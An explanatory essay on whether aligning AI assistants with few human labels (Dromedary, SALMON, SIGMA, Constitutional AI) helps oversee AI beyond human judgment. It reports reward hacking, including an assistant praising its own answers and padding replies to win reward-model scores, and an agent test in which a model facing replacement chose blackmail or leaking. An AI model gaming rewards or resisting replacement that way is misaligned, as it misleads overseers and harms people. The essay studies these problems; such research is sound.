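# What alignment with few human labels implies for overseeing AI beyond human judgment

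## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. At first, developers aligned language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by training them on human labels. A label is a person's demonstration or judgment for one training example, such as a good answer written for the model to imitate or a choice of the better of two model answers. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they are only as reliable as the judgment of the people who give them.

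Since 2022, several research groups have tried to align AI assistants with very few human labels. In this approach, called self-alignment, they write a short list of principles for how the assistant should behave or how to judge its answers, then let the model produce and grade most of its own training material. Some of these groups presented their results as steps toward scalable oversight, which is, loosely, the supervision of AI on work that people cannot judge reliably. Needing fewer labels supports that much larger claim only under several further assumptions.

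### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, until it predicts each next word well. The resulting model can reproduce many facts but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush, then rambled on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, responded as if to a question. It named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

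The usual way to close this gap has three steps, and the standard account of them is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from the observation that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to provide training data that the web text lacked.

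The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were about 13,000 good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained the model to predict these answers word by word. They used the same learning rule as in the earlier training on web pages, but with better-chosen text.

Next the contractors ranked answers that the model had written, for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model: a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The common training rule takes the difference between two scores and turns it into a prediction about people. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

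$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant moves away from the model it started as, because a reward model is reliable only on answers roughly like those it was trained on. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3 without this training, though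 GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

The final step ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using only the scores of a reward model that people had already trained. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, pointed out that RLHF had in this sense already begun to automate supervision, and they automated more of it with a method called AI feedback. They showed a model two answers to a harmful request together with a written principle, asked it which answer was better by that principle, and trained the reward model on its choices. About ten principles replaced the human labels for harmlessness, but the training still used human labels for helpfulness. They had some grounds for trusting the model's choices. On 438 test comparisons, their larger models, when allowed to reason step by step, were approaching the performance of reward models trained on several hundred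 thousand human labels.

A reward model, whoever trained it, is a stand-in for what people want, and reinforcement learning is good at finding its errors. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not want. According to Lambert, the score typically keeps rising during training while the quality of the answers, measured another way, levels off and then falls.

Training models in mathematics and programming often doesn't require a reward model, because a program can check the answer directly. Lambert reports that this kind of training takes up a growing share of the computing power used to build leading models. But a program can rarely test whether an answer was honest, kind, or safe to act on.

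### Two problems under one name

The term "scalable oversight" entered the literature in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper imagines a robot that tidies an office and says the true measure of its work is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. Developers can't spend hours on every training example, so they use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may learn to push the mess under the rug. The paper describes the problem as making good use of limited oversight. In one version it proposes, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps a tenth, but is evaluated on all of them. In a variant, the robot can ask for the reward on the attempts where it would learn most from it.

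In that whole discussion the careful inspection gives the right answer. It just costs too much to do often.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. No system in 2022 was that capable across a broad range of tasks, so they proposed studying the problem with people who lacked the expertise for the task at hand. In their example, taken from Cotra, a group without medical training tries to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from both the research literature and a lot of nonsense. The group may not consult doctors or textbooks, and doctors grade the result only at the end. In a small first trial, participants answered hard exam questions, and questions about a story they had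 no time to read, with the help of an assistant that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The two definitions differ most clearly at the extremes. Suppose a company has a million easy chats to rate, which is close to a real case. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,418,091 human preference labels behind LLaMA-2-Chat, an assistant that Meta released that year. At a minute each, those labels would take almost twelve years of full-time work. A careful reader could rate any one of the chats without trouble, so a method that got the same result from a thousand ratings would completely solve the company's problem.

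Suppose instead that a model has written a single proof, in ordinary mathematical prose, that no living mathematician can follow. The company could hire a thousand mathematicians and give each of them a year, but if none of them can tell a sound step from a clever mistake, their ratings will be guesses. A version that a computer could check line by line would settle the matter, but most of the work people hand to AI has no such version. The chats are expensive to rate, but the proof is beyond the raters' competence, so neither more labels nor a method that needs fewer of them would help.

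Real cases often fall somewhere in between. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. On this view, oversight depends on how much human time a developer can spend on each action, which determines how subtle a bad action must be to go unnoticed. He grants that there is no practical difference between "too expensive" and "impossible" when an action is so subtle that checking it would take more than the project's entire budget. But he expects dangerous actions by the first very powerful systems to be less subtle than that, and thinks people reason badly about oversight when they forget this.

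Events have given this view some support. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. It argues that the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. The cost of human review therefore remains a problem even when experts can still judge the work.

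Bodkin and colleagues give the 2016 and 2022 definitions separately, but many other authors combine them. *Concrete Problems* is the usual citation for both, and Bowman and colleagues themselves cite it for the idea of supervision that keeps working past human level. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both credit the 2016 paper with the competence question, which concerns systems more capable than their evaluators. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behavior as separate challenges, but groups both under "scalable oversight." In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) use the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones and don't mention a human budget.

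The two meanings of "scalable oversight" make one inference look more direct than it is. Aligning an assistant with a few hundred lines of text is plainly progress in the 2016 sense, which is about supervising AI with little human feedback. Whether it is also progress in the 2022 sense, which is about supervising AI that may exceed human judgment, depends on what else is true.

### The argument in four premises

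Papers on self-alignment tend to move from the cost of human labels to the limits of human judgment within a paragraph. In *SALMON*, Sun and colleagues first say that human labels are costly, then that existing methods assume people can always demonstrate or evaluate the task, which may not hold for more advanced models. They warn that such models might come to prioritize pleasing their evaluators over being accurate. They propose to address both problems by giving the AI a few general principles to apply itself.

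Bai and colleagues were more cautious. They gave two reasons for using AI feedback, efficiency and the oversight of systems beyond human level. They made the second conditional on the supervising AI growing in ability along with the AI it supervises and staying aligned with what people intended.

The newest version is *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. The researchers gave a model a written specification of good behavior and a short list of topics and dangers. The same model then invented the training scenarios, wrote the grading criteria, graded the answers and learned from the grades. *SIGMA* calls the usual reliance on stronger models or curated data a supervision bottleneck and an instance of scalable oversight.

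None of these papers sets out the reasoning in full. Reconstructed, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers have aligned capable assistants with few new labels.
2. The human input that those counts leave out need not be supplied again for each stronger model.
3. Guidance that people give on tasks they can judge carries over to tasks they cannot judge.
4. The model's own judgment, which replaces theirs, stays right under training pressure.

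Therefore, alignment can go beyond human judgment without matching growth in human input.

The evidence for premise 1 includes assistants such as Dromedary. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained it with fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, as they report in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. One explanation for why so little was enough is elicitation, the idea that the base model already has most of what an assistant needs and training merely draws it out. Lambert finds this idea useful, but thinks it fits light training better than the heavy reinforcement learning now used on leading models. The section "How two assistants were aligned with a few hundred lines of human text" covers the methods and results behind this premise.

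Premise 2 is needed because of the word "new" in premise 1. A method can depend on hidden supervision, meaning human work that nobody counts as a label for that method, such as the text of the web or the labels that went into an earlier model. The section "The human input that the counts leave out" is an attempt to identify it. Hidden supervision doesn't defeat the argument if later models can reuse it, but it is less clear whether they can. Sun and colleagues point out in *SALMON* that the teams behind two well-known RLHF assistants had to refresh their human preference data weekly because the old labels no longer fitted the improved model's outputs. As a solution, they propose a reward model that developers can carry from one model to the next. "Total input, marginal input and the rate of growth" distinguishes between all the human work a method rests on, the work that one more model adds,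 and how the need for such work changes as models improve.

Premise 3 shifts the argument from the cost of human labels to the limits of human judgment. It requires the guidance to hold up where people can't judge the results. Zhang and colleagues trained their model only on single chat exchanges, then tested it as an agent that handles email and learns that it is about to be replaced. Its average rate of blackmail, leaking and lethal choices fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent. The training carried over to a very different setting, but people can recognize blackmail when they read it, so the test doesn't show whether the guidance would hold up beyond human judgment. The section "Whether supervision on easy tasks carries over to hard ones" covers experiments on that question.

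Premise 4 has two parts. First, the model must have sound judgment, and developers must be able to elicit it without telling the model the answers. "Getting a model's own judgment without labels" covers this part. Second, the judgment must stay sound when it is used as a reward. In *SIGMA*, the judge and the learner start out as the same model, so they may share blind spots, and the learner may find answers that the judge wrongly rates highly. "Training on a model's own judgment, and the human work that remains" examines what happens in this kind of training and how often people have to step in.

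The conclusion is about growth, so it can be true even though the total human work behind today's assistants is enormous. There may also be other ways to reach it, such as debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. People still judge, but perhaps need to judge very little. "How many human judgments a debate between AIs needs" tests whether debate supports the conclusion, and "What the evidence supports" returns to all four premises together.

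## How two assistants were aligned with a few hundred lines of human text

Premise 1 is that developers have aligned capable assistants with few new labels. The most ambitious example is from 2023, when a group at Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts Amherst released an assistant named Dromedary and then a successor, Dromedary-2. Both are outdated as assistants in late 2026, but they are still a good test of the premise because their makers started from base models and didn't use the human labels for helpfulness that Constitutional AI had needed. The makers also published the principles, the prompts and some embarrassing failures.

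### The four stages of SELF-ALIGN

SELF-ALIGN, the method behind Dromedary, trains a base model on text the model wrote itself under human guidance. Sun and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta. LLaMA wrote nearly all of the questions and demonstrations, whereas OpenAI had relied on users and contractors for its own.

Stage one produces the questions. The researchers took 175 example tasks that another team had written for a method called Self-Instruct, had LLaMA write more tasks like them, removed the repetitive ones and added the rest to the pool of examples. They also wrote 20 questions themselves, one for each type that a language model tends to get wrong, such as questions that need legal expertise, knowledge of the future or real-time information ("what is the weather like in New York?"). LLaMA then listed new topics for each type and wrote questions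 about them. This produced 267,597 ordinary questions and 99,121 of the difficult types.

The weather question shows why the awkward kind of question matters. LLaMA can't look up a weather report, but its training text contains many of them, so the most likely continuation of such a question is a forecast. When asked about the weather in New York that day, it predicted wind and a high of 18 degrees Celsius.

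Stage two gets better answers by using the same tendency to continue a text as it began. Each query went at the end of a long prompt, which opened with 16 principles for an assistant called Watson. Some concern conduct, such as discouraging illegal or harmful activity. Others are advice on method ("step-by-step") or facts about the system, such as principle 9, that Watson is a static model with no real-time information. Five worked examples followed. In one, a user asks about the weather, and Watson first writes "internal thoughts", noting that the question needs current information and that principles 3 (be helpful), 7 (admit ignorance) and 9 apply. It then tells the user that it has no weather sensors and suggests a forecast website or the local news.

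Given this prompt, LLaMA handled new queries in the same style. When one query requested directions from a hotel to "the mall", LLaMA wrote that directions require real-time information, cited principle 9, told the user it had no GPS or traffic data, and suggested a map or a local resident. No one had written a rule about directions, so the model had matched a new case to an old one. It may have matched them too closely, because under principle 10 Watson was supposed to ask for clarification when a query was ambiguous, and this query didn't specify which mall. The researchers chose this example for display, so the typical answer was probably no better.

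In stage three, Sun and colleagues discarded low-quality answers, which left 258,878 query-answer pairs. They then deleted the principles, worked examples and internal thoughts, and trained LLaMA to produce each answer directly from its query, a step they call "principle engraving". The trained model no longer needs the long prompt, and it did better on alignment tests than LLaMA did with the prompt. But the human text describes how to answer, not which answers are right, so the model also learns any mistakes that get past the filter.

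At this point the model gave curt replies and sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. Stage four was meant to fix both problems. The researchers gave the model a new prompt describing an "extensive" version of Dromedary that writes long, well-organized replies, and had it answer the queries again. They then trained the original LLaMA on the resulting 358,777 answers to produce the final Dromedary.

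The researchers then asked the final model about the weather in New York. It responded with the city's population, 8,804,190 as of 2020, and its land area. It had learned not to invent a forecast but hadn't learned to admit that it lacked one, even though the researchers had used almost the same question as a seed and a shorter version of it as a worked example. A likely cause is principle 8, which instructed Watson to recite related paragraphs when a question concerns something covered by a source such as Wikipedia, as New York is.

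Sun and colleagues count 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples, for a total of 216 items. The examples run to several lines each, but the whole set is still fewer than 300 lines. Each item corresponds to about 1,200 training pairs in stage three. They compare this with 77,000 annotations for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model from the 2022 paper that set the standard three steps. That figure seems to include 31,000 prompts that carried no human label; the demonstrations and rankings come to about 46,000. Including prompts is reasonable, since 195 of Dromedary's own items are prompts, and either figure is more than 200 times Dromedary's total. The 216 items exclude some data that the researchers borrowed, which the next section covers.

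### How Dromedary performed

HHH Eval tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with about 200 pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher probability, so guessing earns 0.50. The researchers compared both versions of Dromedary with LLaMA, with ChatGPT as it stood in 2023, and with Alpaca, an assistant trained on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003. They trained their own copy of Alpaca from the same LLaMA.

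| | LLaMA-65B | Alpaca-65B | Dromedary, after stage three | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The comparison with Alpaca is good evidence for premise 1. Text-Davinci-003 had learned from human feedback, so Alpaca indirectly benefited from a large amount of human labeling, and Dromedary still beat it from the same base model. But nearly all of the gain is in harmlessness. With about 50 pairs per category, Dromedary got roughly ten more pairs right than LLaMA on harmlessness and one more on honesty. Even before any training as an assistant, LLaMA picked the better answer 77 percent of the time, as one would expect if the later training mostly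 elicits what the base model already has.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to prompt false statements from models, the share of written answers that were truthful rose from 0.57 for LLaMA to 0.74 for Dromedary after stage three. The share that were both truthful and informative rose much less, from 0.53 to 0.57, because a model can avoid falsehood by saying little. The final model did this when the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, replying that it was unable to answer and recommending the local library. Stage four raised the combined share to 0.61, still well below the 0.84 achieved by Vicuna, a chatbot trained on about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT.

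The final version gave longer answers than its curt predecessor but did worse on several multiple-choice tests, including HHH Eval. Sun and colleagues call this loss from longer answers the "verbose tax".

To compare whole answers, the researchers used questions collected by Vicuna's developers and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge the responses. Dromedary won against Text-Davinci-003 and Alpaca and lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. The researchers had put two sample conversations before each question to improve Dromedary's responses. They left human evaluation to future work, along with experiments that would remove individual principles to see which ones mattered. The results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show how much the 16 principles contributed.

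### SALMON and a reward model that reads principles

SELF-ALIGN trains a model to imitate its own best-behaved answers. It never shows the model which of two answers is better, as reinforcement learning requires. In their second paper, Sun and colleagues conceded that such methods still lagged behind RLHF and proposed SALMON, which adds a reward model and replaces the contractors who would normally train it.

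They started by repeating SELF-ALIGN on LLaMA-2-70B, a newer base model from Meta. They added a seventeenth principle, about replying in the user's language, and a sixth worked example, which gave a detailed answer about ideas for a child's birthday. Including this example in the prompt made stage four unnecessary.

The resulting assistant then produced the preferences. It wrote two answers, A and B, to each query, and the researchers asked it which was better by a single principle, such as being concise. The preference score was the difference between the log probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. Because models often favor an option for its position, the researchers asked again with the answers swapped and averaged the scores.

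An ordinary reward model trained on such data learns to give high scores to generally good answers. Sun and colleagues wanted one that would score answers by whatever principles it was given, so they mixed reversed principles in with the ordinary ones. In their example, two answers are rated on three principles. Answer A scores 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for being specific, and answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. The instructions reverse the ethical principle and ask for the less ethical answer. The researchers label each case by the principle with the widest gap, which here is ethics, where B leads by two points. Because that principle is reversed, they label A as the preferred answer. A reward model that favored ethical answers regardless of the instructions would get this case wrong, so training pushes the model to use the instructions.

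The training rule is the usual one for reward models. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\theta) = -\mathbf{E}_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the query, $y_i$ is the preferred answer and $y_{1-i}$ the other, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the training data, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the predicted probability of the preference, as in RLHF. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, so training works hardest on confident mistakes. SALMON changes what goes into the formula. A model, where RLHF has a contractor, determines $i$, and the reward model reads the principles together with the query.

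In the last step, reinforcement learning, the researchers attached a random sample of principles to each query and trained the assistant to give responses that the reward model scored highly under them. The principles came from a new list of 14, some of which, such as protecting privacy, had not appeared in the reward model's training comparisons. Because the principles are text in the reward model's input, the researchers could change what it rewarded by rewriting a sentence. They relied on this when the assistant began to exploit the reward, as the next section describes.

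The reported human input for Dromedary-2 is 6 worked examples and 31 principles, 17 for SELF-ALIGN and 14 for reinforcement learning. That total excludes the ten principles used for the preference scores, which partly overlap with the 14.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers tested how well the assistant could judge answers, using pairs that people had already compared. When asked simply which answer was more helpful, it agreed with the people 68.4 percent of the time. When asked which was more harmless, it agreed 54.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance. It may have done better when given the more detailed principles. The finished reward model did do better, but it had also been trained on human comparisons that aren't included in the count of human-written lines. Sun and colleagues also found that the assistant sometimes struggled to tell which answer was more helpful,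 so they added a bonus for long answers to general questions.

The main result came from MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Dromedary-2 scored 7.37, while LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same base model using many human labels, scored 6.88. Dromedary-2 had scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so SELF-ALIGN alone roughly matched Meta's assistant on this test. Nearly all of the lead came from reinforcement learning, which helped mostly by improving replies to follow-up questions.

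One of the researchers' hand-picked examples shows an improvement in substance. The task is to find the remainder when twice a number is divided by 4, given that the number itself leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly wrote twice the number as $20x + 8$ but gave the remainder as 8, which is impossible when dividing by 4. Afterward it gave the right answer, 0.

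Dromedary-2's lead over LLaMA-2-Chat is less secure than the MT-Bench scores suggest. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared answers to 805 prompts with those of Text-Davinci-003, LLaMA-2-Chat won 92.66 percent of its comparisons and Dromedary-2 won 88.32 percent. The researchers justified their bonus for longer answers by noting that users and RLHF-trained assistants tend to prefer them. GPT-4 was also RLHF-trained, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may reflect its preference for longer answers, though the published scores don't show how much.

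By then, HHH Eval had become almost uninformative. LLaMA-2-70B scored 0.86 with no assistant training, against 0.87 for ChatGPT and 0.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat. Applying SALMON directly to this base model gave overall scores between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the set of principles. Base LLaMA's score had risen from 0.77 to 0.86 from one generation to the next, about as large a gain as SELF-ALIGN had achieved with its principles.

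Premise 1 is still well supported despite these doubts. A small team built an assistant roughly as good as Meta's on the tests of the day, while writing a tiny fraction of the new text. It is unknown whether human users would also find it roughly as good, because Sun and colleagues again deferred human evaluation.

### The researchers' case for scalable oversight

The first paper's goals were mostly about cost and quality. Human annotations are expensive and can be unreliable, narrow or biased, and a short list of principles avoids much of that. IBM Research's project page, *Dromedary*, has the same emphasis and describes the aim as helping models follow users' intentions and be more truthful.

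The first paper does bear on oversight in one way, because Sun and colleagues wanted a method for developers who can't, or prefer not to, copy an assistant that somebody else has already aligned. Alpaca and Vicuna got their good behavior from such copying. Whoever trains the most capable model in the world can't do the same, since no better model exists to copy. If self-alignment works only by copying a stronger, aligned system, it can't help at the frontier, where people most need oversight.

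*SALMON* acknowledges that humans could still evaluate the models of 2023 and explicitly directs its argument at later ones. The researchers compared the few general principles they had in mind to Asimov's three laws of robotics. They asked whether AI feedback could fully replace human feedback in aligning a model from scratch, and called their results a "definitive confirmation".

Replacing labels with principles has some merit. A label covers only one answer, which a person must first judge, while a principle such as "admit what you don't know" also covers answers nobody has read, including some nobody could assess. If a model applies the principle correctly, people can guide work they cannot check. SALMON's reward model makes this more practical because developers can revise the principles during training without collecting new comparisons.

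The weak point is the assumption that the model applies the principle correctly. A judge has to know something about protein folding to tell whether an answer about it admits what its author doesn't know. Using a principle moves this hard judgment from a person to a model, so we need a reason to trust the model's judgment where people can't check it. Sun and colleagues came close to this point when they listed SALMON's limitations. Dromedary-2 still made up facts and reasoned badly at times, which they suspected was partly due to the reward model. They suggested giving the reward model external fact-checking tools, which would help where the facts are already on record.

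### What the tests could establish

Both assistants were tested only on work that somebody could already grade. People had chosen the better answers in HHH Eval in advance. TruthfulQA has reference answers, and the models that scored the written responses were trained on human judgments of truth. *SALMON* also reports results on reasoning problems with known solutions and on short programs that a computer can test. GPT-4, itself trained with RLHF, judged the answers to open-ended questions.

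These were sensible choices for measuring an assistant, but they make the results uninformative about scalable oversight in the 2022 sense, which has to work when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. One of the Vicuna questions gives the function $f(x) = 5x^3 - 2x + 3$ and asks for $f(2)$. Dromedary found the right value, 39, while Text-Davinci-003 gave 43 and Vicuna gave 19. A person can check these answers with school algebra. GPT-4 graded the harder open-ended questions on MT-Bench, where its own answers scored 9.0, well above Dromedary-2's 7.37, so a stronger system was grading a weaker one.

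Even in 2023, the researchers could have run a more informative experiment by adapting the medical example from Bowman and colleagues. People without medical training would write the principles and worked examples, and the model would use them to align itself on medical questions. Doctors would then compare its answers with those of a model trained on doctors' labels. If the self-aligned model did well, that would be some evidence that principles can guide a model beyond the competence of the people who write them. Neither paper includes such a test.

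One of Dromedary's failures suggests what such a test might have caught. In one of the five worked examples, a user asks Watson who Zhiqing Sun is. Watson replies that it lacks specific information about every person and asks for more context. When the researchers put the same question to the finished Dromedary, it described a computer scientist born in 1966 who taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Sun, the paper's lead author, was then at Carnegie Mellon. The researchers recognized a violation of principle 7 at once because they knew Sun. The answer was fluent and specific, and would have seemed plausible to a reader who had never heard of Sun.

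## The human input that the counts leave out

In their comparison of recent assistants, Sun and colleagues list six demonstrations and no preference annotations for Dromedary-2, but they describe its training data as including 320,000 human preferences. These figures are consistent only if the comparison leaves out labels that people had already produced for other models. Premise 2 is about this kind of input, so it needs a fuller account.

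### The borrowed preferences

The researchers trained SALMON's reward model, whose scores drove the reinforcement learning, on the 320,000 preferences before training it on the assistant's own comparisons. The preferences came from two public collections, 160,000 from each, and were meant to help the model generalize better and resist reward hacking.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered one collection, HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two responses at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and chose the better response, while others tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At a minute each, 160,000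 choices would take one person about sixteen months of full-time work.

Sun and colleagues misleadingly call the other collection, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), "synthetic". According to Stanford's description, people wrote all the text, and the preferences come from votes in 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so if a later comment has a higher score, the dataset's makers infer that readers preferred it. Nobody voted in order to train an AI, but the votes are still human judgments of quality.

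Sun and colleagues tested several judges on comparisons from HH-RLHF, and the results give some idea of what the borrowed preferences contributed. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge agreed with the human choice. For the last column, they added a sentence, presumably to the worse answer in each pair, that praised the response as helpful, accurate and safe.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, with self-praise |
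|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, borrowed preferences only | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Assistant before reinforcement learning, asked directly | 68.4 | 54.3 | 20.0 |
| Finished reward model, given principles to match the test | 72.1 | 71.2 | 17.3 |
| Finished reward model, told to penalize self-comment | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

Training on the borrowed preferences alone produced a reward model almost as accurate as the finished one. Adding the assistant's comparisons raised accuracy by less than a point on each of the first two tests. These results somewhat overstate the value of the borrowed data, because the test questions came from one of the same collections as that data. Still, the assistant was barely better than chance at judging harmlessness, so it's hard to see how its comparisons alone could have brought the reward model to 71 percent.

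The assistant's comparisons did add the ability to follow written principles, which matters most in the last column. They also seem to have made the reward model more likely to favor flattering responses, since its accuracy in that column fell from 56.3 to 17.3 percent. Adding principles against this, such as one that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response, raised accuracy to 89.8 percent.

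### Fixes that came from reading the answers

In preliminary runs, the researchers found three ways in which the assistant earned high scores without giving better answers. It offered general advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own responses, and taught too much, for example by adding a similar worked problem after solving the one in the question. The researchers had to notice these habits before they could write an extra principle against each one. These three principles aren't among the 14 for reinforcement learning, so the published total of 31 doesn't include them.

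In ordinary RLHF, the remedy would have been to collect new human preferences on the latest model's answers. Writing three sentences takes far less work, and Sun and colleagues report that the sentences worked very well. But before writing them, people had to read the outputs and recognize that something was wrong, which is easy with self-praise and would be much harder with a subtle error in a long proof. The researchers suggested that language models might write such descriptions in future.

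They made other corrections in code. The assistant sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages, so they added a bonus for matching the user's language. On general questions, a length bonus gave an answer of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) about 2.4 points more than an equally good answer of 500, which on the reward model's scale corresponds to a 92 percent chance of being preferred. On reasoning problems, they penalized length instead. Each rule expresses a human judgment about what makes an answer good, but a count of labels would not include it.

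### Questions, examples and the text of the web

Training the assistant also required questions. The researchers used about 150,000 prompts: 90,000 from ShareGPT (a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations), 40,000 from OpenOrca, and 10,000 each from Dolly and OpenAssistant. They kept only the user's first message and discarded the answers. For reinforcement learning, they added 7,500 math problems. These prompts show what people ask but little about what a good answer looks like. The first Dromedary generated nearly all its questions from 195 seed prompts, so the approach can probably work with far fewer borrowed questions.

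The principles and worked examples also build on earlier work. Sun and colleagues drew the original 16 principles partly from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on which instructions improve a model's answers. They took the sixth worked example, about a child's birthday party, directly from FastChat, an open-source chatbot project. A short list of rules is easier to write after other teams have found out which rules are useful.

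The largest human input missing from the counts is the text on which Meta trained LLaMA-2. Most of it supplies knowledge, but it also contains many examples of people being helpful, correcting mistakes and refusing to do wrong. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides evidence that these examples matter. Its researchers identified a direction in the internal activity of two trained assistants that corresponds to their assistant character. When they pushed the matching base models along that direction and had them complete descriptions of themselves, the models tended to write as helpful human characters. The researchers concluded that the assistant character comes mainly from such characters, already present in the base model, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI.

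Text about AI also affects alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI systems. Including such text made the models more misaligned when a prompt told them they were AI assistants, while adding extra text that showed AI behaving well made them less misaligned. Changing only the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. A developer can therefore do a good deal of alignment before anyone starts counting labels.

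### What has to be supplied again

A large input matters less for premise 2 if later models can reuse it. The table below sorts Dromedary-2's inputs by what they contribute and whether developers would have to supply them again for a new model.

| Input | What it carries | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's training text | Mostly knowledge, some judgments of quality | One-off, apart from updates |
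| 150,000 prompts and 7,500 math problems | Questions | One-off, until models need harder ones |
| 320,000 borrowed preferences | Judgments | One-off for SALMON, recurring in ordinary RLHF |
| Six worked examples and the standing principles | Judgments | One-off, with small revisions |
| Three fixes for reward hacking, and the reading behind them | Judgments | Recurring |
| Bonuses for length and language | Judgments | Partly recurring |
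| GPT-4's grades in testing | Judgments, shaped by OpenAI's human feedback | Recurring |

Of the human inputs, the principles are the most plausibly one-off. When the researchers moved from LLaMA to LLaMA-2, they added one principle and one example to the SELF-ALIGN prompt and otherwise kept it almost unchanged. The move went smoothly, though it is only one case and the two models are similar.

The borrowed preferences are harder to classify. Anthropic gathered the HH-RLHF data in three rounds, the last with models that it updated roughly every week. Crowdworkers found the models noticeably better as a result of the weekly updates. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split an earlier, fixed set of preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the reward models to train an assistant. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After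 that, the one used in training scored the assistant higher, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. SALMON reused old preferences by adding principles to them, but nobody knows how many generations of models that would work for.

Reward hacking seems to need repeated fixes, because a new assistant paired with a new reward model may hack the reward in new ways, and somebody has to look for them.

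### How other companies' labels get in

Developers can also benefit from human labels they never see by training on a proprietary model's answers. Alpaca, for example, learned from the answers of a successor to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had chosen InstructGPT's contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful outputs, and those contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues objected in their first paper that models like Alpaca still "indirectly inherit" the need for intensive human supervision.

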